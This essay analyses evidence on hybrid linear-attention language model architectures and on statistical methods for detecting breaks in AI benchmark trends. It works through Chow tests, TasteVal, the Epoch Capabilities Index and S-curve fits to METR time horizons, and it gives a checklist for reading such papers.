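The designs look equal if you compare only the first three rows. The test put the hybrid at a disadvantage, though, because MiniMax made it by converting a model that had already trained with full attention. Sun explains that the attention patterns a model uses to retrieve distant text form early in training, and that later training can hardly change them. The table is therefore good evidence against converting a model late, but much weaker evidence against training a hybrid from the start.

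### Kimi Linear's matched test

Moonshot published a more favourable result in the same month. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kimi Linear* as the first time a hybrid with linear attention had beaten full attention in fair comparisons. They trained three models from scratch, using the same recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens for each. Each model had 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for any one token. One model used full attention throughout, one combined it with Gated DeltaNet, and one with Kimi Delta Attention. Both hybrids had three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

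| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| BBH | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER, long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear also improved faster than the full-attention model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. It needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and with a context of a million tokens it generated text up to six times as fast.

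The team also fitted scaling curves to models of five sizes, with 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters. At each size, they searched for the best settings for full attention and used the same settings for the hybrid. This favours the baseline, so the hybrid's lower curve is more convincing than if they had tuned their own design harder.

Kimi Linear's advantage over full attention on long texts came from combining linear attention with leaving positional encoding out of the model's full-attention layers. A version trained with the encoding averaged 51.8 on the long-text tests, slightly below full attention's 52.2. A reader who saw only the headline result would credit the whole advantage to linear attention.

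Kimi Linear doesn't refute MiniMax's finding either. MiniMax's hybrid had also looked fine on several of the short tests in the table. MiniMax saw the deficits only at a larger scale, and M2 activates more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi Linear and trained on about 20 times as many tokens. Moonshot showed that a hybrid could match or beat full attention in a medium-sized model, on a wider set of tests than MiniMax used at first.

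### Olmo Hybrid's savings and difficulties

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. The 7-billion-parameter model is nearly identical to the institute's earlier Olmo 3, but uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers. It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

Olmo Hybrid replaces Olmo 3's sliding-window layers with linear layers and keeps its full-attention layers, which make up only a quarter of the total. The experiment therefore shows that linear layers work better than sliding-window layers alongside full attention. It does not compare a hybrid with a model that has full attention in every layer, although Merrill and colleagues present it as evidence for hybrids over "pure transformers".

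Olmo Hybrid's headline result for long texts also reflects both its different layers and a switch to a method of extending the model to long texts that removes positional encoding. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With the extension method Olmo 3 had used, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9, so 6.0 of the 14.1 points came with the change of layers and 8.1 with the change of method.

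For their scaling curves, Merrill and colleagues trained three designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each at five amounts of data. Their formula separates parameters (N) from training tokens (D):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The hybrid and the transformer had statistically indistinguishable exponents. When the team fixed both exponents at 0.22, the hybrid's B was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. That difference alone would let the hybrid reach the same value of B/D^β with about 44% fewer tokens, in line with the savings at 7 billion parameters. Fixing the exponents makes B easier to estimate but assumes that neither design's curve is steeper.

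Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. That growth is much less certain than the saving itself. At 10²² FLOP, they expect the hybrid's loss to be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Their formula also overestimated the loss of a real transformer, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, by about 0.03, which is nearly as large as the projected advantage.

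The curve for the third design, which uses Gated DeltaNet in every layer, may cross the transformer's beyond the tested range. At 1 billion parameters, the design needs more tokens than the transformer to reach the target loss. At 70 billion, the projection is that the transformer would need about 1.7 times as many tokens as the design. This crossing deserves little confidence because it depends on models 70 times larger than any in the fit, but dismissing the design because of its results at 1 billion would be the same kind of extrapolation.

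If hybrids lower a coefficient and leave the exponents unchanged, they are a useful improvement that saves roughly the same proportion of data at every scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew from a factor of 8 to a factor of 29 within one set of small experiments. Companies would therefore have much less reason to hurry to adopt hybrids than they had to adopt transformers.

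The savings also shrank after pre-training, as Nathan Lambert, a member of the Olmo team, explains in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. When the team applied Olmo 3's fine-tuning recipe, the hybrid did better on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that the recipe's examples, which came from other models, suited the new design less well. The team also had to turn off optimisations in the text-generation software to keep the hybrid numerically stable. This slowed generation so much that reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for the old model. Lambert expected the software to need another three to six months.

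### Which layers do the work

The three teams used different linear layers, which could explain part of their disagreement. Lightning Attention's running memory fades at a fixed rate, regardless of the text. Gated DeltaNet adjusts how much it forgets at each token based on the input, and removes the old value stored under a key before writing a new one. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting rate for each dimension of the memory. Interconnects reports that in the Olmo experiments, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet outperformed the transformer, while one with Mamba-2 did worse. MiniMax's problems with Lightning Attention may therefore not apply to newer layers.

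But Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* that the choice of efficient-attention layer eventually made little difference. They compared a full-attention model with six hybrids that used full attention in every second layer. In the remaining layers, three hybrids used sliding windows of different lengths, and the other three each used a different linear or recurrent design (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). The curves for ordinary loss nearly coincided. On a measure of how well a model uses long texts, the designs differed a lot early in training and then converged.

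To find out why, Qiao and colleagues took trained models and limited how much earlier text each type of layer could use. Limiting the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens made predictions on long texts much worse. Limiting the more efficient layers had little effect, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose memory can in principle cover the whole text. So the full-attention layers were retrieving almost all the distant information, and the more efficient layers mainly affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve it. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens learned this slowest, apparently because nearby text was usually enough to predict the next token.

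Longer training alone can't explain why this differs from the Olmo results, because Olmo Hybrid still had the lower loss after about 800 tokens per parameter, which is within the range Qiao and colleagues tested. Their models had twice the share of full-attention layers, which leaves the other layers less to do. Their models were also small, with at most 104 million parameters in the main experiments (excluding the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers). And Olmo Hybrid's loss was only about 0.03 below Olmo 3's. That difference was equivalent to a third of the training data, but it could easily be too small to see on a plot where the curves "closely overlap".

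Both sets of experiments support keeping some full attention. Qiao and colleagues improved long-text performance by removing positional encoding from the full-attention layers of a sliding-window hybrid, much as Moonshot had done. This favours a structural forecast that developers will use full attention sparingly over one that they will drop it.

### What Kimi K3 adds, and what MiniMax chose next

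Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the first very large test of Moonshot's hybrid design. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that K3 topped WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for building web pages, hours after its launch on 16 July 2026, ahead of every closed model. A hybrid with a crippling weakness at that size would be unlikely to do this, so the result weakens the argument that hybrids fail at scale.

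Kimi reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as the previous generation, K2, and credits Kimi Delta Attention, attention residuals and a sparser mixture of experts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* also credits improved training and data recipes. This gain is poor evidence that K3 is better than a full-attention model of the same size would have been, because nobody has trained that model. Linear attention may have contributed most of the gain or very little of it. Combining the results of separate tests of each component wouldn't settle the matter either, because the gains may overlap, as they did in the LSTM study, where the combined gain was far smaller than the product of the separate gains.

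Moonshot's next choice is more informative. In K3.1 Pro, it replaced the full-attention layers with sparse ones but kept the linear layers. The company knew from its own tests and its customers how K3 behaved, and it could have replaced the linear layers if they had been the weak point.

MiniMax also chose sparse attention, but without linear layers. In its M3 model, the indexer selects whole blocks of earlier tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a matched test at 109 billion parameters. The sparse model performed about as well as the full-attention model on most benchmarks and used 28.4 times less compute for attention at a million tokens. It remained somewhat worse at retrieving information from long texts. MiniMax says M3 needs about a twentieth of M2's compute per token at a million tokens.

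Sparse attention avoids part of the problem that worried MiniMax in 2025, because the model still stores every earlier token separately and can look any of them up. It also fits the type of attention that most leading open models already use, so developers have less software to rewrite. MiniMax's choice of full attention for M2 now looks like a decision to wait until a substitute was ready. Sun wrote at the time that the team was "always working on it".

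### A checklist for reading the next paper

A paper that fails any of the first four checks below is weak evidence that the architecture itself is better. The other checks concern how far a good result applies to large, finished models.

1. **Read the baseline's layer list.** A "transformer" may already have windowed or sparse attention in most of its layers.
2. **Compare the training data and the number of tokens.** A company's previous model almost never passes this check, because its data will have changed too.
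3. **Find out who tuned what.** The result is stronger if the baseline got at least as much tuning as the new design.
4. **Look for a version with only one change.** If the new design also alters positional encoding or the training recipe, the paper should test it without those alterations.
5. **Count the sizes, and divide the size you care about by the largest one tested.** A ratio of 7 is ordinary. At 1,000, a small error in the slope can reverse the result.
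6. **Convert the gap in loss into compute or tokens at each size.** See whether the saving grows, stays level or shrinks, and whether its confidence interval includes zero.
7. **Ignore tests on which both designs score close to 100%.** Give the most weight to tasks that require several steps over the longest texts the model is supposed to handle.
8. **Check the results after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** A lead in pre-training can disappear in either.
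9. **Ask for seconds and dollars as well as FLOP,** measured with software that other developers can use.
10. **Look for a repetition by a team that didn't invent the design,** ideally one that would have preferred its own.

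## Detecting a change in a benchmark trend

Few people outside the large companies can train two matched models and compare them, but anyone can collect the scores of released models. If a new way of building or training AI speeds up progress, the trend in those scores should change. Statisticians call a change in a trend's level or slope a structural break if it is larger than chance would explain. A break alone doesn't show that a new method caused it, because extra spending or a fault in the measurement can also change the trend.

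### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can be too easy to separate strong models or too hard to separate weak ones. The ImageNet classification contest ended once the strongest systems all had nearly perfect scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. Guessing raises the floor to about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100%.

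Between the floor and the ceiling, scores can shoot up even when progress is steady. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In the invented example below, the best model's capability grows by exactly 0.5 units a year, and α is 4 for both benchmarks.

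| Year | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 1) | Hard benchmark (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 100% | 50% |

Progress would seem to be almost flat for three years and then jump suddenly to someone who followed only the hard benchmark, and to have stalled after the second year to someone who followed only the easy one. Averaging the two doesn't help much, because ten points on one benchmark can represent far more progress than ten points on the other.

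### One scale for models and benchmarks

A capability index has to allow for these differences, so Ho and colleagues estimated every C, D and α together, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. Two models that share no benchmark are compared through other models that were tested on benchmarks from both, so they dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

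The units are arbitrary because doubling every C and D while halving every α doesn't change the predictions, and neither does adding the same number to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, to 0 and its α to 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains.

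The fit doesn't use release dates, so a straight trend in the results is a finding rather than an assumption. It does assume that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images.

### How soon a change would show up

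Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to find out how quickly such an index could detect it. They invented a history in which models improved at a steady pace until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise to the scores. They then fitted the index to these scores, and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected once the slope after the bend was steep enough compared with the slope before it, which happened about three months after the acceleration began.

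Noise delayed detection most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models sped up, and 27% faster if all of them did. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a doubling. Three months is probably optimistic for real data, because the simulation doesn't seem to include a delay between a model's release and its test results.

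A more serious weakness is that the method often raised an alarm when nothing had changed. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who had put the chance of an acceleration at 20% would raise it to about 40%. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports false-positive rates of only 5–15% for a different detector, but that detector is designed to detect acceleration that is itself increasing, and Orban has tested it only on simulated data.

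Applied to real scores, Ho and colleagues' method dated a change in trend to April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set. Including the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

### The Chow test

Ho and colleagues call their detection rule ad hoc. A more standard method is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It compares one straight line through all the data with two separate lines, one before the suspected break and one after it:

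F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)].

S₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two lines. There are n data points, and each line has k = 2 parameters, a slope and an intercept. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so S₂ is never larger than S₁. The top of the fraction is the reduction in squared error per extra parameter, and the bottom is the typical squared error that remains.

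Suppose a forecaster has scores for 20 models. The squared errors add up to 100 around one line and 60 around two. Then

F = (40/2) / (60/16) = 20/3.75 ≈ 5.33.

An F of 5.33 is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster chose the date before looking at the scores, because F would then exceed about 3.6 only 5% of the time when there was no break. If the forecaster tried every possible date and kept the one with the largest F, the 5% threshold rises to about 5.9, and 5.33 is not significant. The threshold rises because each extra date is another opportunity for a large F to arise by chance.

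The figure of 5.9 comes from tables by the econometrician Donald Andrews, for a search that skips the first and last 15% of the data. He derived his thresholds for long series without a trend, so they are only a rough guide for 20 models on a rising line. With so little data, it is safer to simulate many series without a break and see how large F gets by chance.

Forecasters therefore have a good reason to write down dates in advance. Someone who predicted before September 2024 that OpenAI's first reasoning models would speed up progress could test for a break at the models' release date using the threshold of 3.6. The higher threshold applies if they chose that date because the chart bends there. In either case, a significant F shows only that one straight line fits badly, which can happen whether progress speeds up gradually or changes suddenly.

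### The break in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used a version of this test on models' "experimental research taste", their skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The model under test proposes experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, codes and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same limits, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

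Their main measure, the compute multiplier, describes how efficiently a model uses computing compared with the expert. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reaches in the full 40, the multiplier is 2. A model weaker than the expert gets a multiplier below 1. o1's multiplier of 0.07 means that the expert would have needed about 7% of o1's computing, or less than three hours, to match its result.

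The direct comparison fails for models so weak that they never reach the score of the expert's first submission. It also can't show how far a strong model surpasses the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared older models with GPT-4 and the newest models with Opus 5.0, then converted the results into multiples of the expert baseline. Changing the basis of comparison could itself create a break in the trend, but these changes fall around the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, far from the break they found.

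The table shows some of the results in order of release. The last column gives the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
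| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Jaffe and Sherburn took the logarithm of the compute multiplier, so that steady doubling becomes a straight line, and tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To allow for the search across dates, they generated 3,000 artificial series without a break by resampling the errors around a single fitted line, and ran the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F that large. Until the break, the multiplier took 14.0 months to double, and since then it has taken only 3.0.

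The 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by resampling their results 1,000 times, first picking tasks at random with replacement and then picking attempts within each task. They searched for the break again in each sample and found it at GPT-5.2 in only 48% of them. In most of the others, it was at a nearby release, such as GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks.

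The choice of models matters too. Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated 20 models and fitted the trend to the 17 that they considered to be at the frontier when released, leaving out Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. This makes sense because a model that trails the leaders is weak evidence of how fast the leaders are improving. But only six of the 17 came out before GPT-5.2, so the earlier pace is much less certain, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months. The break also depends somewhat on the latest results. It appeared in 82% of resampled versions without the two newest models, compared with at least 91% under every other variation they tried.

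The final results show no significant break. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and the largest F statistic was 7.2. That exceeds the critical value of 5.9 in Andrews' tables, but in Jaffe and Sherburn's simulation an F that large arose by chance 12% of the time, so the tables can be too lenient for a short series.

The same experiments therefore show a clear acceleration on one measure and none on the other. Between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by almost 80%, while the final result improved by about 3%. Scores probably level off late in an attempt, which would let a slightly better researcher reach the expert's final score much sooner. TasteVal is good evidence that gains in models' experimental efficiency recently accelerated, but little evidence that gains in the quality of their results accelerated as much.

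### The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch index covers a broader range of abilities. Epoch AI at first estimated that the best models had gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully on four measures, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted the following months.

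A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, was the best predictor for three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a collection of mathematics tests. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. Several curves that speed up gradually also predicted well on individual measures, so the acceleration is better established than its exact shape.

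In September 2026, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the faster line was already 4.7 points above the slower one, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. This counts as a break, at least in mathematics and programming, where the accelerating measures are concentrated.

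The index does not clearly show the second break that TasteVal found in December 2025. Epoch's September data include 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out. Record scores rose by about 12.6 points a year before GPT-5.2 Pro and by about 16.7 from GPT-5.2 Pro onwards. A Chow test for a break at that point gives an F of 1.9, below the ordinary threshold of about 4.3 for 13 models. That threshold applies because TasteVal supplied the date in advance.

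Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, after Epoch had drawn that line. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The line predicts 167.9 for 9 November, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above it. All 13 earlier models were within about 2.2 points of the line.

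One score can't establish a break, and this one is less surprising than the 6-point gap makes it look. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range, which also allows for uncertainty in the index, reached 173.9 on that date. Older scores also change when Epoch recalculates the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, but by September they were 162.5 and 161.7. If the November calculation raised the older models' scores again, part of the gap would disappear once Epoch redrew the trend line.

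The apparent change in the trend is less likely to be a fluke because a second company's model also scored high. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists these models as the top two on the index. But their scores depend on many of the same benchmarks, so a fault in those benchmarks could have raised both.

Fable 5.2 was therefore above trend, but its score does not yet amount to a break. The next few record-setting models should make this clearer. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year in November, the gap between the best model and the old line should grow by another 7 points by May 2027. If there was only a single jump, the gap would stay near 6 points. If the score was partly luck, later models should fall back towards the line. A forecaster could name 9 November now as the date of a possible break and use the lower threshold when testing for it later.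 That test would have to leave out Fable 5.2's own score, since that score suggested the date.

### What creates false breaks

Changing the benchmarks in an index changes the scores of models that nobody has retested. The newest and hardest benchmarks cause the most trouble because few models do well on them at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, the first model to do well on one would score too high, and the trend would appear to jump. To test how much the trend depended on the choice of benchmarks, they refitted the index 100 times, leaving out a random share of the benchmarks each time. The overall pace stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits. Anyone who finds a break in a trend can check whether it also appears with random selections of the benchmarks.

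Bunched releases can also look like faster progress. Suppose AI improves by a steady 12 points a year and a chart shows the best released model's score on each day. If companies release a new model once a year, the chart is on average 6 points behind what they could have released. If they switch to monthly releases, it is on average only half a point behind. The chart therefore gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch, although the underlying pace hasn't changed. Epoch AI corrected for this by drawing a sloping line from each record to the next, instead of keeping the old score until the day of the release, and still found an acceleration.

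Changes in test settings can produce a jump between two models even if the questions are identical. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request through Anthropic's API, evaluators had to either count a failure or pass the question to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they made different choices, and that about 8% of the tasks in one firm's index went to the older model. The amount of computing a model may use also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which raised its compute multiplier by an estimated factor of 1.38, equal to 1.4 months of progress on their recent trend. The interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no effect. A forecaster should check whether the evaluators changed the time limit, the tools or the treatment of refusals near the supposed break.

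A chart of public models shows when companies released their models, which may be months after they built them. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not test it independently. If a company uses a strong model internally for six months before releasing it, progress first looks too slow and then seems to jump. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay hides 7 points of progress, which is more than Fable 5.2's lead over the trend line.

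## What a benchmark result can show about structure

A company that releases a stronger model has usually changed several things since its last one. The architecture, training method, data, amount of compute, tools and test settings all affect the score. A structural claim is about only one or two of these, so a score that fits the claim usually fits rival claims too.

A benchmark score can show that a model improved without showing why. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap that takes about a year and a half to cover at the Epoch index's recent pace. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's loss before any later training, calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026,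 *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, but someone who saw only the scores could have attributed it to a new architecture or a better base model.

### Rival explanations and severe tests

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. Scientists never test a hypothesis on its own, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments and surroundings. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but scientists can't tell which from the failure alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument well beyond physics, and it is now known as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

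Astronomers have met both outcomes. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted, so they kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another planet near the Sun, but there wasn't one, and Newton's theory was wrong.

Trends in AI can also have more than one explanation. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models, but points out that developers made several changes within the same few months. They used more computing power for each answer, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The trend alone can't show how much each change contributed.

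A more recent break is just as ambiguous. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's base models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. One possible cause is that AI systems now speed up OpenAI's research. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) prefers the explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Both explanations fit the existing points equally well, though they imply different future trends, since a backlog runs out and AI assistance should not.

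The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. A forecaster applying this standard would ask how likely the benchmark result was if the claim were false.

How strongly a benchmark result supports a claim about structure depends partly on how likely the result would be if the claim were false, which people tend to forget. Kimi K3's strong results, for example, are weak evidence that linear attention makes models better, because a model that large would probably have done well with full attention too.

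### An S-curve fitted to 15 models

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which disputes METR's interpretation of its time-horizon data. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR considered state of the art when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. They estimated that the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025.

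They then built a structural claim into a second model:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · [1 + γ₂ · r(d)].

Here h is the time horizon and d is the release date. The base component b covers pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning component r applies only to models that reason before answering. Each component follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights. The formula multiplies the components on the assumption that reasoning adds more to a strong base model. In the fitted version, the base component reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough.

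The data provide very little evidence for either date. Eight of the 15 models do no reasoning of this kind, and the last of these came out on 22 October 2024, a month before the supposed turning point for base models. Every later model has both components, so slower progress in the base model and faster progress in reasoning could give the same horizon as the reverse. The turning point for reasoning falls more than six months after the last model in the data. Both dates therefore depend heavily on the assumption that each component follows an S-curve.

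Ge and colleagues fitted five curves to a set of models and compared how closely each curve matched those same models. The last column gives the root mean squared error, calculated with horizons in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
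| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

An in-sample fit like this is a weak test, because a curve with more parameters can follow the points more closely even if it is wrong. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single S-curve has three and the two-part S-curve has six. The comparison also favours the single S-curve because it was the only curve fitted to minimise this error. METR instead fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two.

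The last row shows how badly the table compares shapes of growth. If the reasoning weight is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit at least as well. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, then judged them on minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

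The paper also includes a theorem that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In this idealised version, growth slows each time one component matures. With two components, the product grows as e²ˣ, then as eˣ, and then levels off. The theorem therefore can't explain the acceleration after 2024, which the fitted model produces by switching on the reasoning component.

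### How the S-curves have done since

The single S-curve had its inflection point in June 2025. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so the predicted ceiling was twice the June 2025 horizon. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the predicted ceiling was below about five hours. By March 2026, the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

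Part of that gap comes from a change in the test. In January, METR (2026) re-measured many models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55% would put it at about seven hours. Opus 4.6's best estimate is still well above that, but its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those were often guesses. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more, which makes the single curve very hard to defend.

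The two-part model is harder to test because it gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would give roughly 6.7 hours by then, or about ten hours on the newer scale. Opus 4.6 and Mythos passed both figures before that date, so both curves were too low, and the results don't favor either one.

The forecasts diverge after July, and the evidence so far favours continued growth. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found in its 20 November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new results don't simply continue the old series.

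A clearer test will soon be possible. The reasoning component reaches its inflection point in June 2026 with half of its growth left, so it can raise the horizon by less than a factor of two after that. The base component is already past its inflection point, so it can also add less than a factor of two. The model's ceiling is therefore less than four times its value for June 2026. If horizons double every four months, they will grow fourfold by about February 2027, which is more growth than the model allows.

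In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR had already given its general objection to fitting S-curves. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling Ge and colleagues found, but it also supports their main point, that a good exponential fit does not prove there is no ceiling. They describe their model as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and ask others to check later which curve predicted better.

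Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves was a better test because it measured their prediction errors on later models. But none of the eight was an S-curve, so the result shows that progress sped up, but not whether it will level off.

OpenAI has since published evidence about the base component by releasing the losses of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of about 47%.

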